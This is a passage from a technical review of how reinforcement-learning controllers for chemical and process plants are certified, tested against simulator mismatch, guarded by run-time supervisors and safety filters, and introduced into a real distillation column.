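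In the second stage, a small neural network, the certifier, receives a summary of the search and outputs a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues trained it on 200 policies and then calibrated it on 500 others, which they produced by combining 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds. They labelled each calibration policy by running it in new random scenarios, 70% from normal operation and 30% with added stress. The label $y$ is 1 (unsafe) if the policy failed in more than 5% of these scenarios, and 0 otherwise. The labels exclude the search's own runs, which avoids the bias described above.

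The calibration measures how badly the certifier underestimates risk. Its error on a policy is

$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p)$$

The error is the amount by which a policy's predicted risk falls below its actual outcome, counted as 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. It is always zero for a safe policy, and 0.1 for an unsafe policy with a predicted risk of 0.9. The program sorts the 500 errors and uses the 451st smallest as a safety margin $q$. If a new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds $q$ with a probability of at most 10%. This way of turning past errors into a guarantee is called conformal calibration.

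The decision follows from $\hat p$ and $q$:

- If $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, approve the policy.
- If $\hat p > 0.05$, reject it.
- Otherwise abstain, in which case a conventional fallback controller runs the plant.

Averaged over the two processes, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe. The rate was 8.6% for the best established method in the main comparison, which uses disagreement within an ensemble of networks as a warning sign. DEPLOY-RL reached a decision on 88.6% of policies and the ensemble method on 79.8%. When DEPLOY-RL could not abstain, its rate of false approvals rose to 16.4%.

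DEPLOY-RL's advantage is smaller against a stronger competitor. Jang and colleagues also adjusted the methods so that each reached a decision on 85% of policies. DEPLOY-RL then had a false approval rate of 4.8% and needed 152 simulations per policy, compared with 7.2% and 185 simulations for a method that searches for the pass mark without weighting the conditions. On Tennessee Eastman alone, DEPLOY-RL's false approval rate was 5.1%, so the main claim of less than 5% holds for the average of the two processes but not for each of them.

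### What the 10% guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove that a policy has at most a 10% probability of being both approved and unsafe. The reported 4.4% is the share of approved policies that are unsafe, which is a different quantity. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the first marginal deployment risk and the second selective deployment risk.

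The marginal risk is the share of all examined policies that are both approved and unsafe. It can be much lower than the selective risk, which is the share of approved policies that are unsafe. Suppose the method examines 1,000 policies and approves 200, of which 100 are unsafe. The marginal risk is 10%, so a guarantee that limits it to 10% holds, yet half of the approved policies are unsafe. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk for someone who can tolerate a fixed total number of failures, and the selective risk for someone who wants to deploy only low-risk cases. A plant operator usually wants to deploy only low-risk policies, and Bai and Jin give a method that controls the selective risk directly.

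The measured results were much better than the guarantee requires. The method approved at most 88.6% of policies, since that figure also includes rejections, so at most 0.044 × 0.886 = 3.9% of all policies were both approved and unsafe. This is an experimental result, and the proof does not guarantee equally good results for another set of policies.

The proof can also hold simply because most policies are safe. Suppose 40 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe. At least 460 errors are then zero, so $q$ is zero and the method never abstains. Approving every policy would also have met the 10% limit, because only 8% of the policies are unsafe. If 100 of the 500 are unsafe, the certifier must give at least 51 of them a predicted risk of 0.95 or more. Otherwise, $q$ exceeds 0.05 and the method can't approve anything.

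Both percentages describe a population of policies, but an operator usually has to decide about a single policy. The guarantee also does not apply if that policy comes from a different source than the 500 calibration policies, which happens when a team trains fifty policies and submits the one with the best score, or adjusts a policy by hand.

For a single controller, the engineer can use simpler arithmetic. If 59 random runs from the same scenarios all succeed, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than 5% of the time. This takes fewer simulations than DEPLOY-RL's search. However, good controllers often fail such a short test: one with a failure probability of 3% passes only about one time in six. A test of 500 runs that allows up to 16 failures supports the same claim, and that controller would pass it about two times in three.

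Jang and colleagues specify at least 500 runs for each calibration label, so labelling 500 policies takes at least 250,000 runs. DEPLOY-RL may therefore save effort for a company judging many similar policies, but not for one checking a single controller. The labels are also inexact, since a policy that really fails 6% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of being labelled safe after 500 runs.

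The meaning of "unsafe" depends on the score, which is

$$1 - (0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,r)$$

where $v$ is the rate of constraint violations, $c$ measures the worst cases and $r$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. If $v$ is the share of time steps in violation, a run with $v = 0.2$, $c = 0.2$ and $r = 0.1$ scores 0.82 and passes. In papermaking, where a run lasts 480 minutes, that would mean 96 minutes outside the limits. This may be tolerable for the moisture of paper, but not for the pressure in a reactor.

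Jang and colleagues chose the weights based on their knowledge of the process. Changing them by 20% moved the rate of false approvals by about 1.2 percentage points. If a process has a hard limit, engineers should replace the score with a simple failure event, such as any step above 3,000 kPa, and repeat the calibration.

### SMC-ES

DEPLOY-RL judges policies after training. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, put the statistical test inside the procedure that creates the controller:

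1. Draw a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
2. Adjust the network until it respects every safety limit in these scenarios and its lowest reward is as high as possible.
3. Test the network in new random scenarios.
4. If any of them fail, add them to the set and return to step 2. If none fail, stop.

The second step uses an evolution strategy. It makes many random changes to the network's weights, simulates each variant and moves the weights towards those of the better variants, so it needs no critic. The third step is statistical model checking, which tests a precisely stated requirement by random simulation. Failures found in this step guide the next round of training, but the final decision is based on new runs.

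When the procedure stops, Curcio and colleagues claim with 99% confidence that the controller breaks a safety limit or falls below its stated minimum reward in at most 1% of scenarios. The simple formula requires 459 runs without either failure for this, and they use well over 1,000. The claim is about the one controller the procedure returns, unlike DEPLOY-RL's guarantee.

Repeated testing weakens the claim somewhat, because the proof allows a 1% chance of error for each test and the procedure may test many networks before one passes. If ten networks that fail too often each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that the procedure accepts one of them is nearly 10%. Dividing the 1% among the tests would solve the problem, and the extra runs would need little computation compared with training.

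Curcio and colleagues tried the method on simulated walking and swimming robots, not on process plants. They first applied their safety test to 25 published policies, most of them trained by DRL, and 19 failed. On the hardest task, a humanoid that must run without falling, SMC-ES certified a minimum reward of 12,240, while the best average among the DRL methods compared was 11,888. On the other three tasks, at least one DRL method had a higher average, though a given reward is easier to achieve as an average than as a minimum. The guarantee allows the humanoid to fall in up to 1% of runs, although the researchers write that it never falls, whatever its starting state.

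The humanoid task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one processor. The DRL methods needed between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card. With 1% random noise on the sensors and motors, the certified reward fell by about a tenth.

A failure probability of 1% is too high for many process hazards. For an eight-hour run, it means one failure every 800 hours on average, a rate 125 times HSE's limit for an ordinary control system. To reach that limit, the third step would need 37,500 eight-hour runs without a failure. Training would also become harder, because the network would have to handle much rarer scenarios.

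A follow-up, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), applies the method to very small networks and also returns a region of safe starting states. The guarantee covers a starting state drawn uniformly from this region, so the controller could always fail from states making up as much as 1% of the region's volume. The region is therefore not a region of attraction in the earlier sense. If operators tend to start the plant from one of those states, much more than 1% of runs will fail.

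### When operation differs from the tests

All these figures assume that the plant meets the same conditions as the tests. In DEPLOY-RL's experiments, a 10% mismatch between plant and test conditions raised the share of approved policies that were unsafe from 4.4% to 7.2%. A 30% mismatch raised it to 19.4%, and regular recalibration on new data brought that down to 9.2%. When Jang and colleagues used a certifier from one process on the other, the share was between 12% and 15%.

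An engineer can calculate the worst case for a single controller. Suppose tests have shown a failure probability below 0.1%, but one real run in ten involves a condition that the tests left out. If the controller fails every time in that condition, the overall failure probability could be as high as

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 = 10.09\%$$

Ten times as many tests would lower this only to 10.01%. Finding out what happens in the missing tenth would be more useful. If the tests included every condition but in the wrong proportions, the engineer can correct the result by weighting, as in the cats and dogs example.

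An error in the simulator itself is harder to correct, because it can affect every run. Suppose the simulator uses $x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x$, while the real reactor follows $x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x + 0.1x^3$, as in the earlier example with extra reaction heat. With starting deviations spread evenly between −2 and 2, a million simulated runs produce no failures, and the rule of three gives a failure probability below 3 in a million. On the real reactor, the 13% of starts that lie more than 1.73 from zero all lead to violations. More simulated runs would lower the estimated bound, but the real failure rate would still be 13%.

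*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a neural network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator for each state and action. In the simulator, a controller designed with this bound stayed within its permitted range, while one designed on the simple model alone did not. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random behaviour. Both guarantees hold for the detailed simulator, so they apply to the plant only if that simulator is accurate.

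Measuring the simulator's error takes trials on real equipment. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) repeat each real trial in simulation under matching conditions and use the average difference in outcomes as a correction. Suppose a controller succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs, and in 60 paired trials it succeeds 57 times in simulation and 51 times in reality. The correction is (51 − 57)/60, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 85%.

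In tests on a robot arm that picks up objects, the method saved 20% to 25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise estimate when simulated and real results agreed reasonably well. Increasing the number of simulations to 50,000 did not reduce the uncertainty below a limit set by the differences within the 60 pairs. In another experiment, simulated results had almost no correlation with real ones, and simulation did not help.

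Paired trials are also of limited use for rare failures. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 60 pairs, the rule of three shows only that they disagree in less than 5% of runs. To claim a failure probability below 0.1% on the real plant, an engineer would need about 3,000 pairs without a disagreement.

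## Overriding the controller at run time

If neither proofs nor tests can show that a network is safe enough, an engineer can leave it unverified and put a supervisor between it and the plant. The supervisor is a simpler program that checks every action before it reaches the plant and replaces the dangerous ones. The proof covers the supervisor, the plant model and any controller the supervisor can switch to. It holds for every network, even one that training has ruined, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat it when the network's weights change.

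### Switching to a fallback controller

The classic design is Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process control that was then about twenty years old. It combines an advanced controller (here the network), a fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback can perform much worse than the network because its only job is to maintain or restore safety. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

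The decision module has to switch early enough for the fallback to keep the reactor within its limit. Suppose the example reactor's limit is a deviation of 4 instead of 2, and the disturbance is at most 0.2 in either direction. The fallback is $u = -0.5x$, clipped to the cooling limits. The earlier Lyapunov calculation showed that this rule keeps the deviation within 4 from any starting point in that range.

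If the module switches only when the deviation passes 4, it can switch too late. When a faulty network outputs $u = 1$ at a deviation of 3.4, the deviation reaches 5.08 even without a disturbance, and the reactor can't be brought back once the deviation passes 5.

The module therefore has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover from the network's worst possible next action. With that action and the worst disturbance, the next temperature is $1.2x + 1 + 0.2$, which is at most 4 only if $x$ is at most 2.33. A module that switches based on the temperature alone has to do so at 2.33, well below the limit.

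This calculation relies on a proven fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. A program predicts what would happen if the plant took the network's next action and then followed a sequence of fallback moves. If the predicted run is safe and ends in a state from which the plant can stay safe, the program applies the action and stores the fallback moves. Otherwise, it applies the next move from the last sequence that passed. The fallback can therefore be an MPC controller or even another network. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

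In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a rule for returning control to the neural network and retrain the network while the system runs. Their examples include a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

### Rejecting single actions

A shield checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that would break a stated requirement. The network continues to control the process, even in states where a Simplex module would already have switched controllers. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) write the requirements in temporal logic and generate the shield from them automatically.

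In one study, researchers trained more than 250 agents to steer a particle around obstacles and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a network verifier found inputs that would make each one collide. In longer use without a shield, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%. The shield reduced these rates to zero and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

However, the shield had to check every action, which made the controller 31 to 40 times slower. Corsi and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find the regions of the input space where the network is always safe, and ran the shield only outside them. Verification took about two hours per network. The shield then ran 29% to 45% of the time, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. On a second task, robot navigation, they replaced formal verification with a sampling method, so the guarantee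 there is only probabilistic.

A slowdown of this size matters less on most process plants than on a robot. The bioprocess controller mentioned earlier needs 0.002 seconds per action, so even a fortyfold slowdown would raise that to only 0.08 seconds. The model is a harder requirement to meet, because someone has to know the plant's dynamics well enough to write down which actions are dangerous in which states. The shield also doesn't necessarily choose the best of the safe actions.

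### Making the smallest correction

A safety filter changes the network's action as little as possible. For the reactor, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_{-1 \le u \le 1}\; (u - u_{\text{network}})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |1.2x + u + w| \le 4 \;\text{ for every } |w| \le 0.2$$

Up to a deviation of 2.33, every action satisfies the constraint and the filter changes nothing. Above 2.33, the constraint becomes

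$$u \le 3.8 - 1.2x$$

and the same holds with the signs reversed on the cold side. The table compares the filter with the Simplex switch when the network proposes $u = 1$, the largest cut in cooling:

| Deviation | Action after the filter | Action after the switch | Worst next deviation with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | −0.4 | −1 | 4 |
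| 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

At a deviation of 4, full cooling is the only safe action. The range from −4 to 4 is a control invariant set, meaning that from every state in the range, some permitted action keeps the plant within it, whatever the disturbance. It is the largest such set for this reactor, so a filter that used a wider range would sometimes find no safe action.

The filter guarantees safety but not stability. If the network always proposes $u = 1$, the filter holds the reactor between 3.6 and 4 indefinitely.

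Filters based on barrier functions intervene earlier and more gently. For example, the engineer can require that the reactor never covers more than half the remaining distance to the limit in one step. On the hot side, this gives $u \le 1.8 - 0.7x$. The filter starts to act at a deviation of 1.14 instead of 2.33, and at 3 it requires some extra cooling ($u \le -0.3$). The reactor approaches the limit more slowly, but the network has less freedom.

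The largest invariant set may be impossible to calculate for a larger plant, but a predictive safety filter needs only a small one. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the network's, satisfies all constraints, and ends in the small set. It applies the first action to the plant and plans again at the next step.

On the reactor, the small set could be the deviations up to 2, where the fallback is known to work. Under the worst disturbance, full cooling brings the reactor back to 2 from a deviation of 3.20 within five steps, from 3.68 within ten and from 3.95 within twenty. A longer plan therefore lets the network operate at larger deviations, but it takes more computation and relies on the model over more steps.

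### Does a filter make the controller worse?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance that training can reach. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action would take the plant out of the largest control invariant set. If the filter also runs during training, the plant never leaves the set, and any learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. The best policy for the filtered plant, run through the same filter, then performs as well as the best policy that is always safe.

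Two approximate filters were tested on a simulated car in two navigation tasks. The first, which used a learned function to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some safety violations during training, but fewer than two methods without a filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could then reach a state known to be safe. It had no violations in any of the five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the methods without a filter.

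The second filter works because a stationary car is safe. A reactor that heats itself has no equally simple safe state, since stopping the feed does not immediately stop the reaction. The engineer has to prove that some set of states is safe before the filter can use it. According to Oh and colleagues, standard numerical methods for computing the largest safe set do not scale beyond six continuous state variables.

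### An invariant set for a chemical reactor

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, apply these ideas to a simulated reactor with two state variables, temperature and reactant concentration. The controller sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K and must keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K. They first calculate the largest control invariant set, which covers the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range. So at some concentrations, no coolant temperature can keep the reactor within its limits for long, even if its current temperature is acceptable.

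They used the set in training by starting every episode inside it, penalising actions that would take the system out of it, and returning the simulation to the previous state after each such action. After 10,000 episodes, 20 policies trained this way left the set in an average of 8.4% of test runs. Policies trained without the set left it in 34.3% of runs, and in 14.6% after five times as much training. The 20 policies differed only in the randomness of their training, but the best left the set in 0.02% of test runs and the worst in 13.9%.

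During operation, a program called the Safety Supervisor checks each action:

1. It predicts the next state from the plant model.
2. If that state lies in the invariant set, the plant receives the action.
3. If not, the program retrains the policy on this failure and asks for a new action.
4. If the policy still has no safe action after a fixed number of updates, the program takes one from a backup table.

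With the supervisor, a policy that had failed in 7.9% of tests stayed inside the set in all 10,000 runs of 200 steps each. The retraining also reduced the policy's failure rate without the supervisor to 0.02%.

Disturbances require a smaller set and a stricter check. For each action, the program solves an optimisation problem to find the disturbance most likely to push the reactor out of the set, and rejects the action if that disturbance would do so. Again, none of the 10,000 runs left the set. When the researchers relied on the undisturbed prediction instead, 28 runs (0.28%) left the set.

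The published stability proof assumes the policy can be retrained as many times as it needs to find a safe action. The reactor's control interval is six seconds, and one update takes about two, so there is time for only two updates. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the backup table, which must contain a safe action for every state where the policy might fail. Bo and colleagues suggest filling the table with actions from another stabilising controller or from the calculation of the invariant set.

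"Stability" in this study means that the reactor stays inside the set, not that it converges to a setpoint. The simulated plant matched the supervisor's model except for the bounded disturbance. Under those assumptions, the result is valuable because the network can keep learning on the plant. The proof still holds as the network changes, since the supervisor checks every new version's actions in the same way.

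### Correcting actions with a learned cost

A plant with years of records but no good model can't use such a supervisor directly. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, learn both the policy and the correction from stored data. Their simulated reactor makes a polymer in a reaction that gives off heat and can run away at about 365 K. The controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The data came from conventional controllers with random tunings, which ran the start-up and each of two changes between product grades 100 times.

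A second network predicts the cost of an action, defined as the sum of the errors in temperature and polymer concentration. Its structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so for any state the cost curve is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. The software moves each proposed action a small step downhill:

$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \eta\,\frac{\partial \hat c(x,u)}{\partial u}$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\eta$ the step size.

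The researchers corrected two policies. One simply imitated the recorded controllers, and the other used an offline reinforcement learning method, implicit Q-learning. In the table, 0 corresponds to the worst recorded run and 100 to the best:

| Policy | Start-up | Change to the lower setpoint for polymer | Change to the higher setpoint for polymer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
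| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but hardly changed the average of the strong one. It did help in the worst cases, raising the reinforcement learning policy's lowest score in start-up from 72.7 to 81.1.

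An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but gave less reliable corrections. Its predictions depended mostly on the state and changed little with the action, so they contained little information about which way to adjust the action.

Durkin and colleagues call the method a safety layer, but it has no formal guarantee. The cost measures tracking errors, and nothing in the correction enforces a temperature limit. Even a perfect convex cost does not help if the step is too large. On the example reactor, let the cost be $(1.2x + u)^2$ and ignore the cooling limits. At $x = 1$ with a proposed action of zero, a step size of 0.25 gives $u = -0.6$ and halves the next deviation from 1.2 to 0.6. A step size of 1 gives $u = -2.4$ and sends the reactor to −1.2, no closer to its target than without the correction. The researchers also had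 to tune the step size to avoid overshoot and instability.

### CALF-Wrapper

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, November 2026) presents CALF-Wrapper, a method that needs no plant model and no optimisation during operation. At each step, it chooses between the learned policy and a fallback, based on the value that the policy's critic gives the current state. CALF stands for "critic as a Lyapunov function".

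The software stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts as the critic's value for the first state. If the plant is already in the goal region, the fallback acts. Otherwise the learned policy acts if

$$\hat v(x_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu \qquad\text{or}\qquad U_t < p\,\lambda^t$$

and the fallback acts if neither condition holds. When the first condition holds, the critic's current value $\hat v(x_t)$ becomes the new reference. The threshold $\nu$ is a fixed positive number. $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the second condition gives the learned policy a chance that shrinks over time.

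Each condition can hold only a limited number of times. If the critic's value starts at −4 and can never exceed 0, and $\nu$ is 0.05, the reference can rise at most 80 times. With $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the second condition holds about 20 times on average. After some finite time, the fallback therefore acts alone and brings the plant to the goal, just as it would if it had started from that state.

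The proof's two main assumptions are that the critic's value has an upper bound, which the engineer can enforce by clipping it, and that the fallback reaches the goal from every possible state with at least some stated probability. The combined controller then reaches the goal with at least the same probability. The critic doesn't have to be accurate, because the proof uses it only to limit how often the learned policy acts. The proof therefore avoids the problem described in an earlier section, that even a perfect critic can fail as a Lyapunov function.

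On the example reactor, however, no fallback meets the second assumption, because nothing can bring the reactor back from a deviation above 5. With $p = 1$, the learned policy always chooses the first action outside the goal region. If the reactor starts at 3.4 and that action is $u = 1$, the reactor cannot be brought back. Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper neither detects nor prevents violations of limits on states or actions. A plant with a hard temperature limit needs another filter to enforce it.

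They tested the method in four simulations, each with policies from early, middle and late stages of training. The table covers three of these simulations, with well-trained policies, and shows the average reward and the share of 100 runs that ended in the goal region. The "Guarded" setting lets the learned policy choose at least about a tenth of the actions outside the goal region.

| Task | Learned policy alone | Fallback alone | CALF-Wrapper, Guarded | Actions from the fallback |
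|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341, 77% | −373, 100% | −203, 100% | 85% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −625, 92% | −763, 100% | −481, 100% | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −539, 100% | −660, 100% | −498, 100% | 83% |

In the fourth simulation, a robot can collect treasure on its way to the goal. It earned a reward of 33.3 with the Guarded setting and −30.1 with the fallback. The Guarded setting reached the goal in every run of all four simulations, even with poorly trained policies. But a poor policy can still lower the reward along the way. The vehicle's average reward with the early policy was −1,889, almost three times as bad as with the fallback alone.

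The guarantee also doesn't limit how long reaching the goal can take. In a looser setting, which gave the learned policy at least 70% of the actions, the robot ended only 6% of its runs in the goal region, although its policy was well trained. The fallback would eventually have brought it there in the other runs, but they ended first. A second theorem gives bounds on the time and the expected distance. It requires the software to turn off the random acceptance of learned actions wherever the critic's value is lower than at the start, and the default settings don't do this.

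CALF-Wrapper suits start-ups and grade changes better than steady production. On a column that runs for months, the learned policy would stop acting after the first approach to the setpoint. An operator could reset the wrapper after each disturbance, but the proof would no longer apply with unlimited resets, because the learned policy could then act any number of times.

### How overrides fail

The filter can fail if its model is wrong. Suppose the reactor's heating factor is really 1.3 but the filter uses 1.2. At a deviation of 3, the filter permits $u = 0.2$, which raises the deviation to 4.1 even without a disturbance. The reactor cannot recover from deviations above 3.33, but the filter treats deviations up to 4 as safe. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) cites unmodelled dynamics and the need for very accurate models as reasons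 such methods are hard to use on real robots. An engineer who knows that the factor is at most 1.3 can build the filter for that value, but the largest deviation that counts as safe then falls from 4 to 2.67.

The filter can handle small sensor errors by assuming the hottest temperature consistent with the reading. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, this lowers the largest permitted action at a reading of 3 from 0.2 to 0.08. A sensor stuck at 1 is much worse, because the filter then permits every action and the fallback applies a constant $u = -0.5$, which can't stop the reactor once the true deviation passes 2.5. The network, the filter and the fallback fail together because they share a sensor, whereas an interlock has its own. When Malaniya and colleagues added heavy noise to the critic's value, their controller still reached the goal in every run, but its fallback received correct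 measurements.

**No permitted action.** A disturbance of 0.4, twice the assumed maximum, can push the reactor from 4 to 4.2. The filter then requires $u \le -1.24$, which the cooling system can't deliver, so the optimisation has no solution. If the software repeats its last valid action, and that action is weak cooling, the reactor runs away. Full cooling brings the deviation to 4.04 and then 3.85 if no further disturbance follows. The engineer therefore has to specify in advance what happens when the optimisation fails. A filter that searches for a safe action can also miss one that exists. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, takes a fixed number of steps towards an action that a learned critic rates as safe. If it finds none, it uses a learned fallback, so neither the check nor the fallback is backed by a proof.

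The threshold of 2.33 is correct only if the fallback can apply full cooling. Suppose the fallback is the plant's existing PID controller, with its output limited to 0.6 by operators. If it takes over at a deviation of 3.1, which is outside its region of attraction, the deviation grows to 3.12 and keeps growing. Against a disturbance of 0.2, this controller can guarantee recovery only from deviations up to 2, so the decision module has to switch at 0.67. The reinforcement learning method for tuning PID gains described earlier had the same weakness, since its supervisor could return control to the baseline too late.

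**Frequent switching.** Suppose a network always proposes $u = 1$ and the decision module switches at 2.33 in both directions. The reactor temperature rises from 2 to 3.4 under the network, falls to 3.08, 2.70 and 2.24 under the fallback, then rises to 3.68 under the network again. The cooling valve swings between its extremes every few steps and the temperature never settles, although it stays below the limit. A lower threshold for returning control to the network, such as 0.5, makes the swings less frequent. Keeping the fallback in charge until an operator intervenes stops them. Filters can cause a similar oscillation, which Oh and colleagues call chattering, if the policy doesn't account for the filter and keeps proposing unsafe actions.

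Training with the filter reduces chattering but can make the policy dependent on the filter. At a deviation of 3, the proposals 0.2, 0.5 and 1 all become 0.2 after filtering and earn the same reward. Training therefore does not favor the safe proposal, and the policy may learn to propose 1 and rely on the filter to correct it. It then performs perfectly in every test with the filter on, but sends the reactor to 4.6 in one step if someone switches the filter off. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, policies learned to avoid unnecessary overrides because these put them at a disadvantage against an opponent. A process controller has no opponent, so the designer has to add a penalty for each override. Malaniya and colleagues describe an existing method, SAILR, that adds such a penalty during training.

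## Bringing the controller into a plant and judging the evidence

Proofs, simulated tests and overrides all depend on assumptions about the plant, so some of the evidence has to come from the plant. Engineers usually collect this evidence in stages, giving the controller more authority only after it has performed well with less. The best-documented example comes from a distillation column that ENEOS Materials runs in Yokkaichi, Japan.

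### The butadiene column

The published accounts come from companies with a stake in the result. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, issued two press releases jointly with the plant's owner. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) covers a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The controller's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is also a kernel method rather than a deep network. It calculates its output from the similarity between the current state and sample states. The case is therefore a better guide to the procedure than to the reliability of DRL.

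The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Before the project, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID control nor advanced process control (APC), which uses a plant model to calculate setpoints for PID loops, could automate this task. Rain and snow could also upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

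Sakura's team wanted a process with useful data and a clear objective that still needed frequent operator action. Choosing such a process probably also made the trial safer. If operators can run a column with one adjustment every 15 minutes, they normally have time to take over from a faulty controller. They have much less time with a reactor that can run away within a few control steps.

The project went through four stages:

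1. **Simulator.** Engineers built a dynamic model of the column and trained the controller on it. Yokogawa's release describes a model based on design information, while Control Global describes one based on plant data.
2. **Engineering review.** The team compared the controller's proposed actions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. Experienced operators judged the proposals. If the team could not explain the controller's behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, training resumed.
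3. **Advice.** For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system.
4. **Closed loop.** The controller set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, operators could switch the controller off, and the team had a plan for malfunctions.

The first closed-loop test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 840 hours, operators never had to take over and the column made no off-specification product. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, through daily changes in the feed and outdoor temperatures that vary by about 40 °C over the year. Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

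The companies also report a 40% cut in steam use. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam used when operators maintained the liquid level manually. The figure is therefore not a comparison with MPC, and it does not necessarily mean that the whole column uses 40% less steam.

### What each stage can reveal

Comparing the controller's proposed actions with past plant data can expose absurd ones, but it cannot show that the loop is stable, because the recorded data do not change in response to those actions. The rule $u = -0.1x$, which passed the static checks but let the example reactor run away, would also look sensible in any such comparison.

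The advice stage involves the real plant, but operators can mask the controller's defects by rejecting bad advice. For example, the defective reactor network advises no cooling at a deviation of 1.8. A competent operator would reject that advice and apply cooling, so the temperature record would look normal and the defect would show up only in a log of rejected advice. The team should therefore record every rejection with its reason, and work out what would have happened if the operator had accepted the advice.

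Typing in the advice also adds a delay, which can make a good controller look bad. With no cooling limits and no delay, the rule $u = -1.1x$ removes 90% of a deviation in one step. If each action arrives one step late, the rule is unstable, because its gain is 1.1 and the delay requires a gain below 1.

In closed loop, the rule-based limits can hide defects, as the operators did. A controller that constantly pushes against a limit may have a clean record only because the limit holds it back. The published accounts of the ENEOS column give no count of how often the limits corrected the controller. An assessor would want that count, along with the number of alarms, interlock trips and operator stops.

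### Two studies with deep networks

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues trained a deep network to run a tool factory's compressed-air supply, which has three 30 kW compressors, two of them with variable speed, and about 5 cubic metres of tanks and pipes. They trained the network entirely in a simulator they built from the ideal gas law and about two weeks of factory measurements.

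The researchers then compared the network with the factory's installed controller using one representative day of recorded demand. The network kept the average pressure lower, stayed below the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy. Because the demand came from a recording, the pressures under the network's control were calculated rather than measured. The researchers leave tests over more days and operating conditions to future work.

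Most of the study examines how the network chooses its actions. In one test, the researchers held the pressure input constant and raised the forecast demand. At lower pressures, the compressor output rose with demand, as it should. Two other methods ranked the inputs by their influence on the output, and both put pressure first. For a network trained for only five iterations, the load on one compressor ranked ahead of pressure. Like the engineering review at ENEOS, such checks can expose a badly trained network, but they cannot establish stability because they are static.

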